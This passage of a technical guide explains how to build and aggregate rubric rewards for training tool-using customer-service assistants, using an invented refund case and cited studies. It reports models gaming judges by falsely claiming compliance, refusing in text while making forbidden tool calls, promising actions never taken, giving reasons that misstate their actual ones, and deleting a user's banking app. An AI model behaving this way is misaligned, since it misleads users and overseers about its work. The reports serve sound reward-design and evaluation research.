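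|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Fixed criteria | 60.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria for each request | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| Criteria for each request plus five fixed criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

Most of the gain in helpfulness came from the criteria specific to each request, but with those alone the assistant repeated products and invented IDs far more often. Adding five fixed criteria aimed at such faults removed these side effects but lowered helpfulness by about one point. The fixed criteria made up 30% of the reward in this combined version, and raising their share to 50% in a further test reduced helpfulness.

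Fixed criteria may be enough for a narrow task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A program separately calculates how many of the original words and names remain, which takes little compute but doesn't give credit for a good paraphrase.

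### A refund case

A complete rubric shows more clearly which criteria go to programs and which go to judges. In this invented case, a customer who has been in hospital asks for a refund on unused headphones that arrived 45 days ago. The account also contains a newer order for a phone case. The service policy requires the assistant to verify the customer's identity before opening any order, limits returns to 30 days after delivery, and doesn't let the assistant make exceptions.

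| Criterion | Weight | Checked by | What counts as meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity before lookup | +5 | code | The tool log has a successful identity check before the first order lookup |
| Looks up the correct order | +4 | code | The order number in the tool call is the one for the headphones |
| Explains why no refund is due | +3 | judge | The reply explains that the 30-day return period has ended |
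| Acknowledges the trouble | +2 | judge | The reply responds with sympathy to the stay in hospital |
| Is brief and unrepetitive | +2 | code and judge | The reply is within a word limit and makes no point twice |
| Promises something outside the rules | −2 | judge | The reply offers or implies a refund, credit or exception |

Code should check whatever the tool log records, because the assistant can claim to have verified someone without doing so. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports similar behaviour on 541 requests with formatting rules. After training with a judge-based reward, a model ended 56 replies by claiming it had complied, up from 1 before training, but it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters. A short program can check those rules with certainty. In the refund case, 9 of the 16 positive points depend only on the tool log.

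Code is less useful for detecting promises. A list of forbidden phrases would flag "I can't offer you a refund" and miss "I'll make sure you aren't out of pocket". Gao and colleagues use a program to catch prohibited terms and a judge to assess business risk.

The brevity criterion contains an "and", which can be a sign that a criterion should be split. This one stays whole because a word limit alone would reward a short reply that makes the same point twice.

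The judge also needs the service policy and the order record, because without the delivery date it can't distinguish a correct explanation from an invented one. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge similarly reads a source document that the model in training never sees.

### Checking the judge before training

Gao and colleagues checked their judge against human experts who used the same standards and 1-to-5 scales, so the average scores can be compared as well as the rankings.

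| | Judge's average | Experts' average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality | 4.06 | 4.11 | rank correlation 0.870 |
| Compliance | 4.15 | 4.12 | rank correlation 0.892 |
| Tool use | 4.04 | 4.16 | rank correlation 0.914 |
| Business risk | – | – | 91.7% correct |
| Hallucination | – | – | 82.6% correct |

A rank correlation measures only whether the judge and the experts put replies in the same order. A judge that marked every reply one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. Comparing the average scores is therefore a useful second check, and here they differ by at most 0.12. On 5,000 labelled cases, the accuracy figures correspond to about 415 mistakes about risk and 870 about hallucination. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common the problems were. If 10% of the cases were risky, a judge that never flagged anything would be right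 90% of the time.

These figures also don't cover the judge's single rating for the whole rubric. The model that judged dialogue quality, compliance and tool use was also the starting point for ByteDance's best assistant, so the judge may be biased toward its own style.

A company that scores criteria separately should also validate them separately. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge that found 70% of the cases people had marked for brevity but only 14% of those they had marked for verbosity. An overall agreement figure would hide this difference, which is a good reason to have a program count the words in the refund case.

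It also matters whether a judge tends to wrongly pass criteria or wrongly fail them. On 100 verdicts that annotators had checked, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B was right 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 81%. But Qwen wrongly passed 16 criteria and wrongly failed 1, while Claude wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them. A lenient judge seems riskier for training because the assistant earns credit for things it didn't do. In the researchers' training runs, however, the two judges led to similar results (71.2 and 70.4 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts).

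Mehta and colleagues test each criterion by hand. They grade a reply and check that the judge agrees, then edit the reply so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge objected to "his heart". They fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonants. In the refund case, someone testing the criterion could add "but I'll see that you get your money back" to a correct refusal and check that the judge now detects a promise.

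### Why agreement on ordinary replies isn't enough

A validation sample contains the judge's mistakes in proportion to how often they occur on ordinary replies. Training changes those proportions because it makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong.

Suppose the judge wrongly credits 2% of ordinary replies, which raises their reward by 0.3, and grades all the others correctly and equally. In a sample of 200 replies, that is about four mistakes. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model multiplies the relative probability of the wrongly credited replies by $e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$. Their share becomes

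$$\frac{0.02 \times 20}{0.02 \times 20 + 0.98} \approx 0.29$$

The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 98% to 71%.

Roy and colleagues ran a similar test by attacking rubrics. For each criterion, a model wrote 500 replies meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose, and a separate model checked which of the high-scoring replies defeated it. Rubrics from two methods, AutoRule and AgentEval, helped judges predict human preferences on ordinary pairs equally well, with 68.2% accuracy. Yet the attacks succeeded 50% of the time against AutoRule's rubrics and 33% against AgentEval's. The exact rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the successes they reviewed.

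Judges' agreement with people can rise or fall during training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which concerns factual questions, most judges agreed with people more often after training than before, and the training judge reached 95% agreement on 100 answers. This was probably because the trained model gave more definite answers. But in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, disputed passes became much more common. A company can't tell in advance which will happen with its assistant, so it should repeat the human check on replies from the training run, especially the highest-scoring ones.

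## Scoring tool calls as well as replies

The reward has to cover the assistant's tool calls and their order as well as its reply. In the refund case, a judge that read only the reply would give full marks to a kind message explaining that the 30-day return period has ended, even if the tool log showed that the assistant had opened the order before verifying the customer's identity or had refunded the phone case by mistake. Order matters because a lookup that is correct after an identity check breaks the service policy if it comes first.

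*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often an assistant gets a good result while breaking a rule. It tested three models on τ-bench, where a simulated customer asks for help with flights or online orders, and success depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. A judge then read each full transcript and checked whether the assistant's actions followed the rules, whether its statements about the rules and the customer's data were true, and whether it had done what it claimed. The judge also checked whether the assistant had respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

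All three models had perfect scores for tone, yet between 27% and 78% of their successes failed at least one of these checks. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success (68% to 61%) but lost when only clean successes counted (16% to 27%). GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never made the tool call, which a judge that sees only the reply can't detect.

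GPT-5 was also the judge, so it graded its own conversations. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94%. They did not review the unflagged successes in the same way, so the true share of flawed successes may be higher.

A model can also refuse in its reply and still make a forbidden call. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in plain chat and, in separate runs, with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Safety reminders in the instructions narrowed this gap for all five models but did not close it for any. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse in text and make the forbidden call in the same turn, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that decline after they have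 already issued the call. The rates in the first study may not apply to refund requests, which are much less dangerous, but they show that training a model to reply correctly may not stop it from making forbidden calls.

### Four scores for one conversation

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, designed a rubric reward that grades the whole sequence of calls together with the final reply. They studied the safety of tool-using models in general, not customer service. Their rubrics group the criteria into four dimensions, which could apply to the refund case as follows:

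| Dimension | What it covers | Possible criterion in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | which tools the assistant calls, how often and in what order | The identity check comes before the first order lookup |
| Argument safety | the values it passes to the tools | No call contains a password or card number |
| Response safety | the final message | The reply contains no full card number |
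| Helpfulness | whether the task gets done | The lookup succeeds and returns the headphones order |

For each training case, GPT-5.1 writes the criteria by filling in templates, such as "call tool A before tool B", "keep this amount between 0 and 1,000" or "the reply must not match this pattern". A filter discards any rubric that mentions nonexistent tool parameters. Code then checks every criterion except whether the final reply is a refusal. A small safety model checks that, because refusals take too many forms for a list of keywords to catch.

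Code can check a tool call's arguments in some detail. For example, one check by Gupta and colleagues flags a call if its approval field is empty or contains a value such as "skip_approval". Their checks also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so a developer should test such code on ordinary conversations before using it in a reward.

Forbidden patterns work less well on replies than on tool calls. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained an assistant for financial advisers with a compliance check that combined such patterns with a small classifier. After this training, the assistant reported that a client had withdrawn $500,000 and added that the client might be losing confidence in the market. The remark passed the check, although compliance rules forbid such speculation. Liu dealt with such remarks by training the assistant further on pairs of replies that compliance officers had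 ranked.

### Two levels of averaging

RUBAS computes its reward in two steps. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the assistant meets criterion $j$ in dimension $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of that criterion, the score for the dimension is

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1$$

This ranges from −1, when the assistant meets none of the criteria, to 1, when it meets them all. A weighted average of the dimension scores then gives the rubric reward:

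$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the type of request:

| Dimension | Benign requests | Sensitive requests (legitimate but risky) | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tool-use safety | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging within each dimension first means adding ten criteria about the reply doesn't reduce the influence of the tool calls. But a serious fault can still lower the overall score only slightly. Suppose a developer treats the refund case as sensitive, and tool-use safety has four equally weighted criteria. An assistant that opens the order before verifying the customer, but does everything else correctly, gets 0.5 for tool-use safety and 0.85 overall.

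To prevent this, a developer can mark a criterion as strict. Breaking it gives the whole dimension a penalty score, but the other dimensions keep their credit, which a gate would cancel. If the penalty score is −1, the assistant's reward falls from 0.85 to 0.41. An assistant that makes no calls and declines to help would also earn 0.41 if it failed every helpfulness criterion and met all the others, because tool-use safety and helpfulness have equal weights.

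Loye and colleagues add two further penalties. They deduct 0.6 if the reasoning before the final reply is empty, because a model can learn to omit its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. A single word of reasoning would avoid this deduction. They also give −0.5 to any run that hits the length limit before finishing, whatever happened in it. A finished run that fails every criterion gets −1, so a model heading for a score below −0.5 could gain by never finishing.

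### What the training changed

The training set had 2,353 cases: 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. GPT-5.1 wrote the requests and the simulated settings, which drew on 805 tools. The researchers trained three models with GRPO, sampling eight runs per case, and compared the rubric with two simpler rewards.

The rule reward gave credit for refusing harmful requests without calling a tool, for using only approved tools on sensitive requests, and for calling any tool on benign ones. For the guard-model reward, a safety model read the request and the final reply and returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. In the results below, average risk is the mean failure rate on four safety tests, which include harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The tool-calling score measures ordinary tool use.

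| Model and reward | Average risk (lower is better) | Tool-calling score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.7% | 83.7 |
| Rule | 24.2% | 80.8 |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2 |
| RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| Rule | 26.4% | 81.2 |
| Guard model | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 37.1% | 68.4 |
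| Rule | 24.6% | 0.0 |
| Guard model | 20.7% | 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS reduced risk much more than either simpler reward but lost about four points in tool calling. On Qwen3-14B, its lead over the rule reward was only 1.6 points, which could be chance because the figures come from single training runs. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards produced models that repeated text or stopped calling tools, even when the researchers repeated the training twice. The low risk figures for these models don't show that the training succeeded, because a model that can't call tools has no chance to misuse them. Safety scores for tool-using assistants should therefore be accompanied by tool-calling scores.

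The guard model never saw the tool calls, so its weaker results may partly show the value of grading them. But it also returned only one of two values, which could explain the difference as well. The researchers isolated the effect of each dimension by removing one at a time on Qwen3-8B. The safety score here is 100 minus average risk:

| Dimension removed | Safety score | Tool-calling score |
|---|---|---|
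| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Response safety | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing the tool-use safety dimension from the rubric lowered the safety score by 5.7 points, even though the rubric still graded the reply. This is the most direct evidence here that tool calls need their own criteria. Removing the argument safety dimension raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-calling score by 3.8. A developer who looked only at safety would drop that dimension, which would be a mistake in customer service because many costly errors there are in the arguments, such as a wrong order number or refund amount.

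The choice of weights mattered less. Loye and colleagues also tried letting the language model set the dimension weights for each case. Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, while tool-calling scores differed by at most one point in either direction. They kept the fixed weights, which are also easier to explain and reproduce.

People who edited the GPT-5.1 rubrics for 200 cases mostly made them stricter. Scores from the edited and original rubrics differed by 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same cases on different attempts, the scores differed by about as much (0.12). The difference between edited and original rubrics would probably have been larger if the editors had written their own instead of starting from GPT-5.1's.

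One of the published transcripts shows why it is useful to check how a model avoided a risk. A user asks for as much free space on a phone as possible. Several of the comparison models delete two apps, one of them a banking app. The RUBAS model asks which apps to delete, and the researchers credit it with recognising the danger. But its written reasoning gives a different explanation, that no tool reports the size of an app. The other transcripts show that the search tool does report sizes, but the model never called it.

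The mix of training cases is also a poor fit for a service company, because about 85% of the cases were harmful, while most customers make ordinary requests. Even with the helpfulness dimension, a company that kept these proportions would risk training an assistant that refuses too often.

### Credit for results and credit for steps

A reward for tool use can depend on the final result (outcome credit) or on the steps taken (process credit). Outcome credit lets the assistant choose its own steps, but it gives GRPO no signal when every attempt in a group fails. Process credit distinguishes between failed attempts, but it can also reward an assistant for making the expected calls and then ignoring what they return.

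In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) scored tool calls and replies together. Scale, where they work, built the training set of 3,000 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each run against a rubric for the task, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met, so a run that met three out of five earned 0.6.

The published example concerns support tickets. The model had to compare the number of billing tickets in two periods, find who commented first on the ticket that was resolved earliest, and calculate an average customer rating. It fetched the billing tickets correctly but then followed the wrong ticket, and it searched for the ratings with a tool for share prices. The example shows seven of the 47 criteria. The model met the two about fetching tickets and failed the five about facts it should have found, whereas a reward based only on the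 final answer would have given it no credit.

After training, Qwen2.5-14B did better on MCP Atlas, a set of tasks that require several real tools. A judge compares the final answer with a list of facts it should contain (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, *MCP-Atlas*, 2026). Coverage is the average share of these facts that the answer gets right, and a task normally counts as passed at 75% coverage.

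| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with at least 50% coverage | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with at least 75% coverage | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The sequence of calls doesn't affect an MCP Atlas score, so the model didn't gain merely by making the expected calls, and the score can't show whether the calls were authorised. Dumitru and colleagues did not train with either kind of credit alone, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The trained model was still weak. The best model on Scale Labs' leaderboard passes 83.6% of tasks, although scoring changes in April 2026 make a precise comparison unreliable.

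An experiment on airline customer service shows that process credit can also make a model worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) started with a model that solved 58% of the test conversations. Training with outcome credit raised this to 68%. When they added credit for each turn, including 0.3 for every call that only read data, the trained model solved 54%.

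The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of credit. In a failed conversation, a lookup gained about 0.05 from its own credit but lost about 0.87 because the conversation failed, so training discouraged lookups that the assistant needed. Lookups were also equally common in successful and failed conversations, so rewarding them did not help distinguish the two. The researchers set the credit for lookups to zero, penalised unexpected changes to the database and changed how the two kinds of credit combine. The model then reached 69.5%.

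These results are weaker evidence about process credit than they first appear. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap between 68% and 54% to a different learning rate. An earlier run with outcome credit and ordinary GRPO also ended at 54%. The final gain over outcome credit was 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations.

Giving lookups no credit also creates a problem for compliance. An identity check may have no effect on whether the database ends up correct, but the service policy still requires it. If a developer sets each step's credit by how well it predicts success, a required check can end up worth nothing. One solution is to use outcome credit for the task and subtract points for forbidden calls. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines such a reward as

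$$r = u - \lambda v$$

where $u$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the number of calls that a rule checker would deny, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. In practice, that method uses the two parts as a filter and keeps only successful runs with no denied calls. A filter based on success alone also kept runs that contained denied calls, some of which made changes that the user had requested but the rules forbade.

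Developers must also decide where in a conversation to apply credit. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist for every turn of a conversation and gave credit for an item only if the assistant had already met the items it depended on. In the refund case, a lookup before the identity check would earn no credit. They compared assigning credit to single steps, to turns and to the whole conversation. Step-level credit produced the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed. Credit for the whole conversation was slower at first but kept improving, probably because adding up many verdicts averages out the judge's mistakes.

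With whole-conversation credit, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.8% on a newer version of τ-bench, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. So narrow rubric criteria can work even when every step in the conversation shares one reward.

Other methods change what earns process credit. *TRCA* (2026) adds a reward when a model first meets a criterion, so that repeated routine actions don't outweigh the decisive one. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from long documents, gives process credit only when the answer is correct, because a model could otherwise earn it by listing every name in the documents.

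### The price of a skipped identity check

In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) set the rewards and penalties by hand for a banking assistant with 3 billion parameters. They trained it against a second model that played customers and earned rewards for misleading it. The assistant gained 1.0 point for choosing the right tool and 0.5 for a correctly formatted action. It lost 1.2 for skipping the identity check and 1.8 for never calling the tool that the request needed. A judge added or subtracted up to 2 points for the conversation as a whole.

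On 12 test scenarios, averaged over two runs, the results were:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen | 75% | 100% |
| Account lookup, which verifies identity, comes first | 58% | 83% |
| Strict pass | 25% | 50% |
| Fail | 33% | 33% |

Before training, the assistant passed a customer with an unrecognised $89 charge to a human agent. After training, it looked up the account and filed a dispute. The failure rate did not change, because the assistant now failed on procedure and conversation quality instead of tool choice. In about two of the 12 scenarios, it still didn't look up the account first, which a bank could not accept. The strict pass mark also required a minimum training reward, so it wasn't an independent test.

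The published values don't guarantee a negative reward whenever the assistant misses a required step, although Narayanan and colleagues say the deductions ensure this. A correctly formatted action with the right tool earns 1.5, which is more than the 1.2 deducted for skipping the identity check, so the sign of the total depends on the remaining terms. Under GRPO, only how a reward compares with others in its group matters, and a high mark from the judge could offset the deduction in that comparison.

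The researchers chose the values based on how stable early training looked and did not test how much the results depend on them. The experiment therefore can't show whether 1.2 was too low, or whether the deduction caused the improvement in identity checks. Liu did test different values for the financial assistant. A penalty of 5 for breaking a compliance rule was too small, 10 worked, and 20 brought no further gain. Yet a penalty of 5 ranked every run that broke a rule below every run that didn't, since the other terms add up to at most 3. Ranking the runs correctly was evidently not enough, so a bank that sets such a deduction should train with several values and count the skipped checks each time.

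## Combining the criteria into one reward

The aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward and determines whether good marks on some criteria can make up for a failure on another. Four invented replies to the refund request show how much the choice of rule can matter. The rubric has 16 positive points, and none of the replies makes a forbidden promise.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
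|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity before lookup (+5) | – | met | met | – |
| Looks up the correct order (+4) | met | met | met | – |
| Explains why no refund is due (+3) | met | – | met | – |
| Acknowledges the trouble (+2) | met | – | met | met |
| Is brief and unrepetitive (+2) | met | – | met | met |
| Points | 11 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Rubric reward under a weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

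Reply A opens the order without verifying who is asking, then explains the refusal briefly and kindly. Reply B verifies the customer and finds the right order, but it refuses bluntly, gives no reason and repeats itself. Reply C verifies the customer, finds the right order and explains the refusal briefly and kindly. Reply D is a short, kind message with no tool calls.

### How a weighted sum can reinforce a breach

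Another name for the weighted sum is explicit aggregation. Its scale doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, so points work as well as fractions of 16. The average is 10 points, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(11-10)^2 + (9-10)^2 + (16-10)^2 + (4-10)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{18.5} \approx 4.30$$

The advantages are therefore $1/4.30 \approx +0.23$ for A, −0.23 for B, +1.40 for C and −1.40 for D. Training makes A more likely and B less likely, even though A broke the rule that protects the customer's account and B did not.

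Reply C has by far the largest advantage, so the assistant can still learn to verify customers if it sometimes produces replies like C. Early in training, it may not produce any. Without C in the group, the average falls to 8 points, and A's advantage rises to +1.02, while B's is only +0.34.

A weighted sum lets criteria compensate for one another. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion essential if its "omission invalidates the response". A weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition, because a response that omits an essential criterion loses only that criterion's points.

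If the identity check is worth more than 7 points, B scores higher than A. To rank every verified reply above every unverified one, the check must be worth more than 13, because the other positive criteria total 11 and a forbidden promise subtracts 2. But even a weight of 100 makes no difference in a group where no reply checks identity. If all the replies resemble A or D, GRPO still reinforces A.

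### What compensation does to a trained model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best evidence that this happens in real training, although it studies medical assistants. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

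| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

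The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Changing the weights or shortening the replies barely helped. Every rule that stopped rewarding criteria individually recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more. The training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3.

The researchers also found a way to detect the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase also changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion went practically unpenalised. A service company could run the same test cheaply by removing the identity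 check from good conversations, adding a sentence of sympathy and comparing the rewards.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes putting related criteria into groups and paying for a group only when the reply meets all of them. If $q_i$ is 1 when the reply complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

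where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. For a negative criterion, complying means avoiding the fault, so its weight counts as positive.

With this grouping, the assistant gains the most reward by learning the missing behaviour in a nearly complete group. Suppose the identity check and the lookup form one group, worth 9 of 18 points, and the two behaviours are independent. If the assistant verifies 20% of customers, making correct lookups ten percentage points more common adds only 0.010 to the average reward, compared with 0.025 under the weighted sum. If it finds the right order 90% of the time, making identity checks ten percentage points more common adds 0.045, compared with 0.031 under the weighted sum.

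In the refund case, a developer might also group the explanation with the ban on promises (5 points) and sympathy with brevity (4 points). Reply A then loses its 4 points for the lookup but earns the points for both of the other groups, and totals 9. Reply B also gets 9, all from the procedure group. Both replies have an advantage of −0.20, so training no longer favours Reply A, which broke the procedure, but it doesn't favour Reply B, which followed it, either. Points still add up across groups, so a good explanation can make up for a skipped check.

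In the medical experiment, the rewritten groups also had failure clauses, which are sentences in the text the judge reads. Each names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the reply contains. Before training, adding a needless medical test to an answer raised its score by 0.3 points under the weighted sum and lowered it by 5.8 under the rewritten groups. Removing the clauses from the reward lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points after training.

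It isn't clear that the all-or-nothing scoring matters, since giving partial credit within each rewritten group worked about as well (36.3). No version of the reward returned appropriateness to its level before training. Answers still grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800, because adding material for another group raised the reward.

Grouping requires a model to sort and rewrite each rubric once before training. The researchers did not measure the cost of running the judge. They tested medicine, science, general dialogue and writing, but not customer service. On writing tasks, the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so compensation doesn't harm every kind of task.

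### Gates on essential criteria

A gate goes further than a group and cancels the whole reward when the reply fails an essential criterion:

$$R = m \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, and $m$ is 1 if the reply meets every essential criterion and 0 if it fails any. With a gate on the identity check, the four replies earn 0, 9, 16 and 0 points. The average is 6.25 and the standard deviation is

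$$\sqrt{\frac{6.25^2 + 2.75^2 + 9.75^2 + 6.25^2}{4}} \approx 6.72$$

The advantages become −0.93 for A, +0.41 for B, +1.45 for C and −0.93 for D. Training now reinforces the blunt reply that followed the procedure and discourages the pleasant one that didn't.

But A and D get the same advantage, even though A exposed an order to a stranger and D only failed to help. A developer can fix this by triggering the gate only when the assistant opens an order without a check. D then keeps its 4 points, and the advantages are −1.21 for A, +0.29 for B, +1.46 for C and −0.54 for D. A reply that needs no lookup, such as an answer about opening hours, would also avoid an undeserved zero.

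Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They labelled each criterion essential or additional and allowed scores between 0 and 1. The reward is zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two score at least 0.5 but less than 1. It is also zero if the response contains a repetition loop or mixes languages.

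Before applying the gate, the method stretches the group's scores on each criterion so that small differences count. If every reply scores below the threshold, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, so that no failing reply gets full credit. But as the formulas are written, the best of these replies gets exactly 0.5, which the gate treats as partly satisfied, so it can still pass. This can't happen with yes/no verdicts, because when every reply fails, they all get 0.

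On three training sets, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, compared with a reward that checks only outcomes. The method also introduced rubrics, new ways of checking criteria and the stretched scores, so these comparisons don't show whether the gate helped.

The main drawback of a gate is that the assistant learns nothing from a request if every reply in the group fails, because the rewards are then all equal. This happens most often when the assistant rarely passes the gate and so most needs to learn the rule. With 16 independent replies per group, it happens in 44% of groups when the assistant passes 5% of the time, and in about 3% when it passes 20% of the time.

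Letting failed replies keep a small part of their score doesn't solve this under GRPO. Suppose they keep a tenth, so A gets 1.1 points and D gets 0.4. If every reply in the group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction, and training reinforces A just as it would without a gate. The developer then has to choose between no training signal and one that favours the failed reply with the highest score.

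### Dependencies between criteria

A softer rule lowers the credit for a criterion when the reply fails another criterion that the first depends on. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. They distinguish weak prerequisites, strong prerequisites and activation conditions. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out medical caveats applies only if the reply gives medical advice.

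Each kind of dependency has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit that survives if the condition fails. By default it is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \bigl[1 - (1 - \lambda_{ji})(1 - \hat q_j)\bigr]$$

where $D_i$ is the set of criteria on which $i$ directly depends. The reward is the usual weighted sum with $\hat q_i$ in place of the verdicts. If every $\lambda$ is 1, the result is the ordinary sum. If every $\lambda$ is 0 and the verdicts are yes or no, each failed condition cancels the criteria that depend on it, which Lv and colleagues call hard gating.

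In the refund case, suppose the identity check is a strong prerequisite for the lookup, and the lookup is a weak prerequisite for the explanation. In reply A, the lookup keeps 0.2 of its credit and the explanation keeps $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. A's total falls from 11 points to

$$4 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.68 + 2 + 2 = 6.84$$

B still has 9. The advantages are −0.48 for A and +0.01 for B, so training discourages the breach without cancelling everything A did well.

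Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, three times each, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tasks:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependency graph with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of replies, people preferred the model trained with the graph to the one trained with the weighted sum in 72.9% of non-tied cases. The graph's content also matters, since using randomly rewired graphs gave slightly worse results on the medical test than using no graph.

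The poor result for hard gating applies to gates like those in the medical data, where each rubric had about 11 dependencies and a small language model judged every criterion. One wrong verdict could cancel several correct ones. A single gate based on the tool log has little of that risk.

The graph adds only about 4 milliseconds per reply during training, but a developer has to trust it. Two annotators found that 91.7% of 180 sampled dependencies were valid. They did not look for missing dependencies, and a missing one between the identity check and the lookup would bring back the original problem.

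Writing the condition into the criterion is simpler than using a graph. When Lv and colleagues did this and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, about half the gain from the graph, which raised it to 73.3. In service work, "looks up the correct order" would become "looks up the correct order after a successful identity check". With that wording, A gets 7 points and B gets 9.

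### One verdict on the whole rubric

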